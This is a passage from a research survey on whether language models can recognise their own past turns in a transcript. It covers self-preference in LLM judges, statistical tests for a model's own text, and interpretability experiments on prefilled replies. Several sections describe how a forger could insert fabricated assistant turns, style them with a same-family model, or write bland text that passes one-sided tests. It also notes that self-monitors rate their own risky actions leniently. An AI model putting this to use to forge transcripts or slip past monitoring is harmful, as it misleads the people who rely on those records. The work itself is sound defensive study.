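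Even with a perfect reference, a judge that can't answer a question is also badly placed to grade answers to it. It may guess, and a judge that guesses will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, which looks like a strong bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They kept the question and the better answer the same, but replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer by another model. For each question they calculated

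Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

An evaluator shows self-preference only to the extent that it favors its own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers. For example, when Qwen 2.5 72B compared wrong answers to competition math problems with correct ones, it gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers about 34%, so its self-preference was about 20 points. Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers 28.3% and other models' about 30%, so it showed no self-preference.

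Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using nine datasets and more than 37,000 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some judges still favored their own answers, including several of the larger Qwen models and Llama 3.3 70B, which had 23 points of self-preference remaining on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

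The control weakened the evidence for self-preference most in the study that started the debate, by Panickssery and colleagues. On that study's CNN/DailyMail news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49.2% and gave other models' inferior summaries about 67%. It showed a similar bias against its own text on XSUM, and so did GPT-3.5 on both collections. These results come from only 59 to 173 summaries each, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. The method also requires only that both summaries lose to the same third one, so the other model's summary may still have been better than the evaluator's. Still, if GPT-4 could recognize its summaries and didn't favor them once the comparison was fair, recognition can't have caused much favoritism.

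Roytburg and colleagues report results for three of the judges in Mahbub and Feng's study, and only Llama 4 Scout kept a positive bias, of 6.5 points. Recognition and preference could remain correlated without any average bias, since a judge can still favor the wrong answers it labels as its own.

### Claimed programs and missed bugs

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that answer yes or no to each item on a checklist. For programming problems from LiveCodeBench, each item was a test, so the researchers could check the judge's answer by running the program. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked failed tests as passed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own programs by its average error rate on programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

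GPT-5 overlooked 38% of the failures in its own programs but only 1.9% of those in unrelated models' programs, a ratio of about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overlooked 30% of its own and 17% of unrelated models', a ratio of 1.8. Better models' remaining bugs are harder for any judge to spot, which inflates these ratios. When Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, GPT-5's ratio was still between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Most judges showed much weaker effects on instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Several judged their own medical advice more strictly than other models'.

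The researchers also asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. The table shows the self-preference ratios for outputs the judges correctly claimed and for those they failed to claim.

| Task | Own outputs the judge claimed | Own outputs it did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical chat (HealthBench) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

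In programming, judges were nearly twice as likely to miss a failure in a program they claimed as their own than in one by an unrelated model. They were less likely to miss a failure in a program they wrote but didn't claim than in the unrelated model's. For instructions, the difference between claimed and unclaimed outputs is within the margin of error. For medical chat, the only effect was that judges were stricter with the outputs they failed to claim.

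Pombal and colleagues see this as support for Panickssery and colleagues' account, but the quality heuristic predicts the same table. If a judge misses a bug in its own program, it will mark the test as passed and, because the program looks correct, be more likely to identify the program as its own, whereas it will do neither if it detects the bug. Recognition and leniency would then be correlated because both depend on whether the judge detected the bug. GPT-5's very high ratio may have a similar cause, since the misunderstanding that led GPT-5 to write a bug could also keep it from detecting the bug later, whether or not it recognized the program.

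### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that model judges rate low-perplexity text higher than people do, whether or not the judge wrote it. They proposed that this preference for familiar wording explains self-preference without recognition, because a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

This would also explain the synonym experiment. Mahbub and Feng chose that alteration because methods for detecting machine-written text rely on a similar effect, in which small changes to a text tend to alter its perplexity most for the model that wrote it. Swapping two words therefore makes a text less familiar especially to the model that wrote it. If judges prefer familiar wording, the swap would reduce that model's preference for the text more than another judge's.

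If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own outputs and other models' equally when both are highly familiar. Pombal and colleagues tested this with their nine open judges. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical chat and 0.94 for instructions. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain all the self-preference in programming, although the margin of error is wide (1.10 to 2.61). In the other two tasks, the judges showed little self-preference on these outputs.

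Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided model-written text by giving ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the same list of 200 prewritten sentences about a story's events, characters, setting and style. Each model picked the 20 most useful sentences, and did this 30 times. The models' selections differed enough that a simple program could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

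Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. But some models made selections that nearly every judge liked, and some judges gave high ratings to everything. After Chae and colleagues corrected for both effects and excluded two judges that gave almost every selection the same few scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. They argue that a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, so a preference for familiar text should have appeared in these ratings. This argument assumes that a shuffled list of other people's sentences is more familiar to the model that chose them, which is less obvious than the same assumption about text the model wrote.

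Familiarity and recognition may not be competing explanations, because familiarity could be how a model recognizes its own text. Panickssery and colleagues make the same point about wordiness, arguing that if a model identifies its summaries by their length, then length is part of how it recognizes them. The two explanations have similar consequences in a transcript, since a fabricated turn with wording the model finds familiar would benefit in either case.

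### A taste that models share

A judge might also favor its own text because it likes the way language models write in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with data that Laurito and colleagues had published in 2025. Five models had each written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five then chose between a model's description and a person's description of the same item. Żatuchin fitted the results to the equation

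yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j].

Here yᵢⱼ is how often judge j chose writer i's description over the human one, and μ is the overall average. The term aᵢ measures how much the judges as a group favored writer i, and bⱼ measures how much judge j favored model-written text in general. The last term applies only when the judge and the writer are the same model, so γ is a judge's extra preference for its own text.

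Each of the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The judges' extra preference for their own text was much smaller, at 1.9 percentage points across all three kinds of item (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). To see how easily chance could produce this, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five writers, treating each pair as the same model. Seventeen gave a value at least as high as the real one. The study would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

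The same analysis found a preference of about 15 points in data from Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one model-written passage. Żatuchin points out that a passage a model wrote about a question also contains the answer that model believes is correct. The models may therefore have preferred passages that agreed with their own answers, as in Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment.

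A shared preference for model-written text explains why a judge would choose its own text over a person's, but not why it would choose its own over another model's. Laurito and colleagues did not have judges make that second choice or ask them to recognize their own text, and none of the five models was newer than 2024. Żatuchin also declares a commercial interest, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

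Judges can have opposite biases that average out to nearly zero. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of answers that two strong reference models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They compared how often each judge picked its own answer with a baseline from pairs written by other models. According to Żatuchin's summary of their results, eight judges favored their own answers and nine favored the other answers.

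Models share some of their preferences only with other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin reports that judges favored output from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though they never scored their own output. Someone who wants to fabricate a turn for a particular model could therefore gain an advantage by having another model from the same family write it.

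### Labels and roles

After the blind ratings, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had supposedly made each selection. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had rated almost equally. They described each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and half of these descriptions were false.

Labeling a selection "own" raised its average rating by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, equally for true and false labels. The real source made no measurable difference. Six of the ten judges rated selections higher than in the blind condition when they were labeled "own" and lower when they were labeled "another". Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings for selections labeled "own" and did not change the others, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for selections labeled "another". The judges also rated research proposals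 labeled "own" higher overall, but lower on feasibility.

This result is much more consistent than that of Panickssery and colleagues, whose swapped names changed preferences on only one dataset. It is good evidence that a model's belief that it wrote a text can change how it rates that text. But the judges had to get that belief from the label, because they showed no sign of recognizing which selections were their own. If they had, false labels should have worked less well than true ones.

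The role marker on an assistant turn in a chat transcript is such a label, since it attributes the turn to the model. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), ten leading models rated actions such as code changes and steps taken on a computer. The models often rated the same action more favorably when it appeared in their own turn than when it was presented neutrally. A model that monitors its own behavior may therefore judge a risky action more leniently than it would if it saw the action as someone else's.

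Unlike the explicit labels, the role marker had its strongest effect on actions that the judge had just generated. The effect was much smaller or absent for actions by other models or people. Perhaps the models distinguished to some degree between their own actions and inserted ones without being asked. If so, a program could compare a model's ratings of a turn in the two formats and treat unusual leniency in the assistant role as a sign that the turn is genuine.

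But a model usually takes an action because it thinks the action is good, and it may simply make the same judgment when rating it. Having the judge rate other models' actions that it would also have chosen could help separate the two explanations. If it were as lenient toward those as toward its own, the leniency would show only that the judge would have taken an action, not that it had.

### What this means for checking a history

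Tests with explicit labels show that authorship can influence a model's opinion of a text, and the tests against stronger and weaker writers suggest that its opinion also influences whether it claims authorship. A model checking a transcript is especially exposed to the second effect. Suppose it claims as its own 80% of the turns that seem good and 40% of those with a visible mistake, whoever wrote them. If 90% of its genuine turns seem good and the rest contain a visible mistake, it will claim 76% of them. It will claim 80% of the turns from a forger who writes only good ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 48%, slightly worse than chance, and it rejects 60% of the genuine turns that contain a visible mistake.

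Good here means rated highly by the model that does the checking. The forger can match that model's style by asking it, or a closely related model, to rewrite the fabricated turn. Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment suggests that the checking model will then judge the turn by whether it agrees with the content. "I have checked this customer's identity and approved the refund" describes careful work in a plain, cooperative tone, and few models would disagree with it.

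The opposite error, denying a turn the model did write, matters most after something has gone wrong. Suppose a company finds that an assistant deleted customer records and wants to know whether the model wrote the turn that ordered the deletion. By then the mistake is obvious, and a model that judges authorship by quality will tend to deny having written the turn, even if it did. If the model still can't see a mistake, it may instead claim a faulty program as its own because the program looks correct, and it would do the same if an intruder had planted the fault.

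## How a model's own text differs statistically from other text

When someone asks a model whether it wrote a turn, the model's opinion of the turn affects the answer. A program with access to the model's probabilities can avoid this by running the model over the transcript, looking up the probability of each token in the turn, and calculating how strongly the wording suggests that the model wrote it. The strength of this evidence depends on what is known about the other possible writers and the conditions under which the model would have written the turn.

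### Two known writers

Suppose a turn has only two possible writers, the model and one other, and the program has the probabilities of both. At each position, the model gives the actual token xₜ a probability p(xₜ), based on everything before it in the transcript. The other writer, perhaps a different chatbot, gives it q(xₜ). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the whole turn under p divided by its probability under q. Its logarithm is a sum over the tokens:

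log ratio = Σ [log p(xₜ) − log q(xₜ)].

Each term in the log-likelihood ratio is the token's surprisal under the other writer minus its surprisal under the model, so a positive total means the text is more probable under the model. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test of the same text catches more forgeries at a given false positive rate than comparing this ratio to a threshold.

If the model wrote the turn, each token adds on average

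D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero only if they are identical. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives the divergence between two models over a whole text as the sum of the average divergences at each token, so the evidence accumulates as a turn gets longer. If the other writer wrote the turn, the total falls by an average of D(q‖p) per token, which is usually a different number.

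With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A likelihood ratio of a million to one corresponds to 13.8 nats, so if the divergence is D nats per token, the program needs about 13.8/D tokens on average to reach it. At 0.1 nats per token, that is 138 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. At 0.01 nats, it is 1,380 tokens.

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) applied the same theory to telling machine text from human text in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*. They built on earlier work that treated authentication as a statistical test. For a fixed false positive rate, the share of forgeries that the best test misses shrinks roughly as exp(−nD), where n is the number of tokens. They also concluded that closer imitation of the genuine source is harder to detect because it makes D smaller.

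The forged message "I have checked this customer's identity and approved the refund" has about 12 tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, it would provide 1.2 nats of evidence, or odds of only about 3 to 1. The reply "Who's there?" in the knock-knock joke would provide almost no evidence.

A single token can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose Claude picks indie games over blockbusters 99% of the time, and the other writer picks each half the time. The other writer is then 50 times as likely as Claude to pick blockbusters, so finding that choice in a turn gives 3.9 nats of evidence that Claude didn't write it. That is as much as 39 tokens at 0.1 nats each. Most of the evidence in a turn therefore comes from the few places where the model has a firm preference that other writers don't share.

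### An unknown writer

A program that checks transcripts rarely knows q, and a bad guess at q can mislead it. When the true writer may be neither of the two candidates, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives the average growth of the log ratio per token as D(f‖q) − D(f‖p), where f stands for the true writer's probabilities. If the guessed writer is a worse match for the true one than the model is, this number is positive, and the program accumulates evidence that the model wrote a text it didn't write.

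An alternative needs only the model's own probabilities. For each token, the program subtracts the entropy of the model's prediction, Hₜ, from the token's surprise, Sₜ, and adds up the differences:

score = Σ (Sₜ − Hₜ).

The score averages zero on text that software sampled with exactly the model's probabilities. For text by another writer, the average surprise per token is H(q) + D(q‖p), and the score therefore changes by an average of

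H(q) + D(q‖p) − H(p)

per token. The test is one-sided, meaning that it flags a turn only when the score is too high. The divergence always raises the score, but a writer with much less variety than the model has a low H(q), which can make the whole expression negative.

For example, suppose the model always has four candidate tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the entropy is 1.75 bits. The table shows eight-token turns by three writers, each with that writer's typical mix of tokens.

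| Writer | Tokens used | Total surprise | Total entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Likeliest 4 times, next 2 times, others once each | 14 bits | 14 bits | 0 |
| A varied writer | Each token 2 times | 18 bits | 14 bits | +4 bits |
| A bland writer | Likeliest token 8 times | 8 bits | 14 bits | −6 bits |

The varied writer's score rises by 0.5 bits per token on average. After eight tokens, the expected score is 4 bits, which isn't enough to catch this writer because genuine scores at that length have a standard deviation of 2.3 bits. After 100 tokens, the expected score is 50 bits and the standard deviation of genuine scores is only 8.3 bits, so the difference is obvious.

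The bland writer loses 0.75 bits per token and passes the test at any length. A program that knew this writer's habit could do much better with the likelihood ratio. The model gives each of the bland writer's tokens a probability of 1/2, while the writer gives each a probability of 1, so 20 tokens would give a likelihood ratio of about a million to one against the model. The one-sided test cannot use this evidence because it has no information about q.

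*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that, for any language model's own text, the score divided by the number of tokens approaches zero as the text gets longer, however strongly each token depends on earlier ones. It also shows, less formally, that at most one genuine text in α² should be more than α standard deviations from zero. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the false positive rate should therefore be at most one in nine. The true rate is probably much lower, since this bound has to hold for any distribution.

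In a demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the score of the model's own text stayed within about two standard deviations of zero. A *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro were several standard deviations too surprising, and about 1,000 tokens were enough to separate them from Llama's own text. The demonstration used only a handful of texts and did not measure error rates.

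Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* fell several standard deviations below zero because Llama had memorized them. On the *Alice* excerpt, Llama's average entropy was 0.11 bits, and the surprisal of the actual words was even lower. A one-sided test would therefore accept a famous passage as the model's own writing, even though the model would be very unlikely to reproduce it word for word when sampling.

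Detectors of machine-written text use the same score. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reverses the score's sign and divides the result by its standard deviation. When the model that wrote the machine text also did the scoring, the detector distinguished that text from human text with an average AUROC of 0.989 across five older models. Surprise alone reached 0.87, and entropy alone reached 0.50, which is chance.

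Machine text scored around 3 on their reversed scale, though, and human text around 0. Plain sampling should have given the machine text a score of 0, so the generation software probably favored likely tokens. The detector worked very well for its purpose, but a program that took a score near 0 as the sign of the model's own text would have accepted the human passages. The human scores fit a hypothesis from *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) that text reads as natural when each word's surprise is close to the entropy at that point.

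Using surprise without the entropy correction can even attribute text to the wrong writer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of models' own text with the surprise of human text, using stories, Wikipedia passages and programs. Most of the models tested were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. These models' entropy rose as they wrote more, while the surprise of human text stayed level or fell slightly. A long passage by a base model was therefore more surprising to that model, on average, than a long human passage.

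Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, instead lowered the models' entropy and made human text more surprising to them. In the largest post-trained models, entropy fell below the surprise of human text. The formula above suggests that this makes foreign text easier to detect, because a lower H(p) leaves less room for another writer's text to be more predictable than the model's own. The size of the change varied between model families.

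### Temperature and missing instructions

All of this assumes the program can recalculate the probabilities the software sampled from, which is often difficult. One reason is temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At lower temperatures it favors likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one.

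At temperature 0.5, for example, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The four tokens in the example now have probabilities of about 73%, 18%, 4.5% and 4.5%. If the program still assumes temperature 1, the model's own text scores 0.39 bits per token lower. The test won't reject that text, but a threshold of zero would be far too lenient, and lowering it correctly requires knowing the temperature. At temperature 0, the model's text is identical to the bland writer's. Flagging scores that are too low would catch the bland writer and the memorized classics, but it would also reject genuine replies written at low temperature. Above temperature 1, genuine text scores too high and starts to look foreign.

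*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) studies the related problem of how an outside checker with a copy of a model can verify that a provider ran it as advertised. Given enough tokens, the checker could use average surprise to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but this method was close to useless when a differently configured model had the same average surprise. The checker did much better if it knew the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. It could then repeat the sampling, and more than 98% of its tokens matched the provider's exactly. The remaining differences came from small rounding errors that vary between computers. Repeating the sampling tests something close to what the software actually did, but the provider has to save the seed and share it.

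Missing context causes a different kind of error. The model's probabilities depend on all the text before a word, including the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. Suppose a developer told a model to talk like a pirate, and a program later checks the transcript without that instruction. The model would assign a very low probability to the reply's opening "Arr", even though it wrote the word. Later pirate words would get higher probabilities, because the earlier ones reveal the style. Dropping the model's hidden reasoning from the transcript could have a similar effect, since the model wrote its visible answer after reading that reasoning.

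The closest measurements come from Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They had Llama 3.1 70B write replies under one of eight system prompts, each describing a character, and then read them under the same prompt or a different one. The model was less certain about its own text, as measured by entropy, when the two prompts differed. Its entropy was lowest when it used its default assistant character both times. The researchers didn't measure the one-sided score, so the result doesn't show how many genuine turns a program would reject.

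### Lower entropy on the model's own text

The ideal reader is a program outside the model, but the model also calculates these probabilities when it reads a transcript. Asvin G. and Lindsey investigated whether they affect what the model does next by measuring its output entropy, the entropy of its next-token prediction, while it read different texts. They found that this entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. They call this implicit recognition because the model's predictions change without anyone asking who wrote the text.

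The most careful comparison used five post-trained open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. All five answered the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky, and then each model read all the answers as assistant turns. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. This can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text than the rest, because then all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. If each model's lowest value had fallen on one of the five sets of answers at random, all five would have matched their own about once in 3,000 tries.

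The researchers tested the effect of the role marker on Llama 3.1 70B. The model's entropy was lower on its own answers whether they appeared in an assistant turn, in a user's message or without any chat formatting, but the difference was largest in the assistant turn. The result also held for all five models when a system prompt told them to act as a pirate or a scientist.

The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference when it read the same answers. This agrees with Bao and colleagues, who found that entropy was useless as a detector with older models. A base model can still assign its own text a distinctive probability, so a program could use that probability to detect the text even though the model's uncertainty can't be used to identify it.

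The difference grew with model size. It was absent or slightly reversed in models with about 2 billion parameters, and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with around 70 billion. Each size class contained two or three models, so the trend is only suggestive.

The researchers followed the change through training in OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters whose developers publish versions from each stage. The developers trained it first on example replies (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally on tasks where a program can check the answer (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). The base version had essentially the same entropy on its own text as on other text. After SFT, its entropy was lower on its own text in assistant turns but higher elsewhere. After DPO, it was lower on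 its own text in all three formats, and RLVR widened the difference.

SFT and DPO don't require a model to train on text it has just written, so the effect can appear without such training. The researchers suggest that training on assistant turns makes a model more confident on those turns, and that this confidence then reinforces itself. The evidence comes from one family of models at one size, so it doesn't establish how general this sequence is.

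### How surprise affects entropy

To find out why entropy falls, Asvin G. and Lindsey stopped Llama 3.1 70B at a fixed point in a text, added a single token, and measured its entropy again. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the likeliest to quite unlikely ones. The results followed an approximately straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

Here H is the entropy before the added token, ΔH is the change in entropy, and S is the token's surprise. The token would add S − H to the one-sided score. a measures how strongly the model's uncertainty responds to unexpected tokens, and β is the relative change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

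As an example with invented values, if a is 0.2, β is −0.3 and H is 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 1 nat would lower the entropy to 0.7 nats, and one with a surprise of 3 nats would raise it to 1.1 nats. If β were zero, the entropy would stay at 1 nat after the first token and rise to 1.4 nats after the second.

The value of a was similar for the post-trained model in a chat, the same model reading web text and the base model reading web text. But β was strongly negative in the chat and near zero in the other two cases, so in the chat the model became more certain even when a token was no more predictable than expected. If every token in a reply had this effect, genuine text would steadily lower the model's entropy, while a forger's unexpected words would keep raising it. The chat measurements were taken at the end of the prompt, where a reply begins, so the drop may not continue throughout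 a reply.

The base model's writing gives some support for this cumulative effect. At low temperature, where the software picks mostly unsurprising tokens, the model's entropy fell as it wrote. At temperature 1, it stayed roughly flat over 20 samples, although Cao and colleagues found a rise with thousands of samples. If predictable text makes a model more certain, a bland forgery might do so too, which weakens entropy as evidence of authorship. Such a forgery can also pass the one-sided test.

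The researchers also looked for a record of surprise in Llama's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads. They grouped the activations by the surprise of the token Llama had just read and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from low to high surprise. They then shifted the activations toward different points on this curve while the model ran, a technique called steering. Shifting toward high surprise raised the model's output entropy, and shifting toward low surprise lowered it. The internal record of surprise therefore helps determine how certain the model is about the next token.

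The activations also contained a record of the model's own entropy, but steering with it had almost no effect. Varying the target entropy over a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in web text. The surprise and entropy steering tests used different layers and strengths, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the model responds to surprise and not to its record of its own uncertainty.

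The researchers also replaced Llama's turns in a conversation with turns by a much smaller Qwen model. The activations for surprise and entropy then pointed in almost unrelated directions, even though the formatting and the model reading the text were the same. A program that reads activations might be able to detect fabricated turns from this difference. The researchers didn't build such a detector, and text from a model closer to Llama in size and style would be a harder test.

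None of these measurements gives a detection rate. The comparisons between models use averages over 20 answers, and entropy also depends on a text's subject and format, so a single low-entropy turn could be a genuine reply or just a predictable list. A model also does not necessarily use this signal when asked about authorship. In the same paper, Llama's explicit reports of prefill relied on a different mechanism.

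Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models are much less capable than the best ones and that their prompts were simple. They ran several of the experiments, including the steering tests, only on Llama 3.1 70B. They also didn't test transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In those transcripts, the model's own turns alternate with files, search results and program output, and an attacker could insert a false report of completed work. The researchers don't know how this close alternation affects the entropy difference.

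## How a model judges whether it meant to write something

A model asked whether it wrote a text has to turn what it has read into a yes or a no, whether or not it uses the probabilities it assigns to the text as evidence. Researchers have studied this step by changing a model's activations and checking whether its answer changes.

### What a small chat model relies on

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) compares a small open chat model with the base model that Meta built it from. The chat model had to recognize its own summaries of news articles and Wikipedia passages, and its own continuations of texts from sources such as Reddit.

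In pairwise tests, the model picked its own text over a person's more often than chance in all four collections of texts, and over other models' text in most of them. Much of this success came from differences in length. Its news summaries, for example, were typically about one and a half times as long as people's. After the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own writing from that of other chat models, though it still beat chance against people. On the Wikipedia passages, where people had written the longer answers, trimming improved its accuracy against them, apparently because the model had been treating length as a sign of its own writing.

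The researchers also showed the model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. They counted a success whenever "yes" had a higher probability for the model's own text than for a person's, even if the model would have answered "no" to both. The table compares the results with a rule that picks whichever text has the lower perplexity for the model.

| Texts | Lower-perplexity rule | Chat model | Chat model without source text or instructions | Base model |
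|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 80% | 57.2% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM summaries | 54% | 61.0% | 40.6% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia passages | 64% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 99% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 48.5% |

On the continuations, perplexity alone would have identified the model's own text almost every time, yet the model was right only about two-thirds of the time. In the pairwise tests against people, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's choice was close to zero in every collection. The model could calculate how likely it was to write each text, but this likelihood had almost no effect on its answer.

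The XSUM results suggest that the model recognized its own summaries partly from their context. These one-sentence summaries are too short to show much style. Without the article and the instructions, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 40.6%, which is below chance. With the article available, the model could presumably compare the summary with what it would have said about that story.

Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned during post-training what its own writing is like. The base model's mistakes give this some support. In pairwise tests with untrimmed texts, it used length as a clue but treated the longer text as someone else's, when that text was usually its own. It detected a difference between the two writers but could not tell which one it was. But the chat model may have learned only what chatbot writing is like in general, since it could barely distinguish its trimmed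 texts from other chatbots'. The researchers reply that similar training makes chat models write alike, so even a model that has learned its own style would struggle with this comparison.

### A direction that controls claims of authorship

The researchers then looked for the part of the model's activations that determines its answer. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly claimed its own text and correctly denied the human one, and averaged the difference between its activations in the two cases. They then removed anything associated only with answering "A" or "yes" or with using words like "I". This left a direction, a fixed pattern of change that they could add to the activations or subtract from them.

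Adding the direction at the right strength, in layers about halfway through the model, made the model claim to have written every text in the test. Subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Asked who wrote a news report about election lawsuits, the unaltered model suggested a journalist, while the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!" The same steering did not make the model say "yes" more often to an unrelated question about people's names, so the direction isn't just a tendency to agree. Subtracting it at high strengths did slightly affect the answers to that question.

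Steering shows that a direction can change the model's answer, but not that the model normally uses it. To test whether it does, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the direction from the model's activations as it answered. The share of texts the model said it had written, counting its own and other people's together, fell from about half to under 30%. They also added the direction only while the model was reading a text, not while it answered. This also made the model more likely to claim the text, and could reverse its choice between two texts.

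The direction is much better at controlling whether the model claims a text than at tracking whether the model wrote it. The model's own texts activated it slightly more than human texts, but on the continuations, the strength of activation explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in the model's confidence. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, such as encouraging advice about regaining control of one's life. The texts that activated it least included irritable forum comments and dense technical prose. The researchers note that these resemble the kinds of text that post-training encourages and discourages, respectively. This fits Davidson and colleagues' conjecture that reward training teaches models which replies to claim.

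Ackerman and Panickssery propose, but did not test, using the direction to defend against fake past replies. A provider would add it to the activations for text the model generates and subtract it from the activations for incoming text, so that the model would not mistake a forgery for its own words. But in an ordinary chat interface, the model's genuine replies also come back as incoming text, so the provider would need its own record of which replies are genuine, and the provider could use that record to check the transcript directly.

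### A forced word and an invented reason

In an experiment that Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey asked Claude models about their own previous turn. In each trial, the user gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked it to say immediately what word it thought of. Lindsey filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually called it an accident.

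A model could reach that answer by using the sentence to work out again how it would have replied. Or it could use the activations it already computed while reading the sentence, which contain a prediction of its reply. Lindsey calls this prediction the model's "intention". The model could also do something in between, because it can draw on anything from the raw words to the most processed activations.

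To find out whether models use the intention, Lindsey planted a false one. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations on the sentence that preceded the forced word. When he used the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to call the word an accident. It often said it had meant to say the word, and gave a reason why the sentence had brought it to mind. In one of the two printed examples, the invented reason was plausible and Claude stated it with confidence. In the other, with "bread", Claude began to justify the word but gave up because the justification was so strange.

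Several controls make simpler explanations less likely. Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the intervention wasn't just confusing the model. Planting the right concept after the forced word, while the model read the user's question, didn't work either. Lindsey also checked whether Claude could still copy the sentence, in case the planted concept had overwritten it.

The timing control also answers part of a more general objection. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggest that planting a concept might make a model more inclined to talk about it. In the forced-word test, the model could then say "I meant it" because explaining itself would let it talk about bread. If that were the only reason, planting the concept during the question should have worked at least as well.

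The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model's layers. In Lindsey's other experiments, where Claude had to detect or name a planted concept, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through. Planting a concept at that layer did not work in the forced-word test, so Claude seems to use different mechanisms to report what is in its activations and to check a past reply against them. Lindsey suggests the check could be a fairly simple circuit that compares the actual reply with the predicted one.

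Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect of the nine released Claude models that Lindsey tested, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The two Opus models were the most capable in the study, but their training also differed from that of the rest, so capability may not be the reason. Lindsey compared the models using each one's best result across many layers and five strengths, with 50 trials at each setting. Picking the best of so many results exaggerates small effects, and the results for some of the weaker models may be little better than chance.

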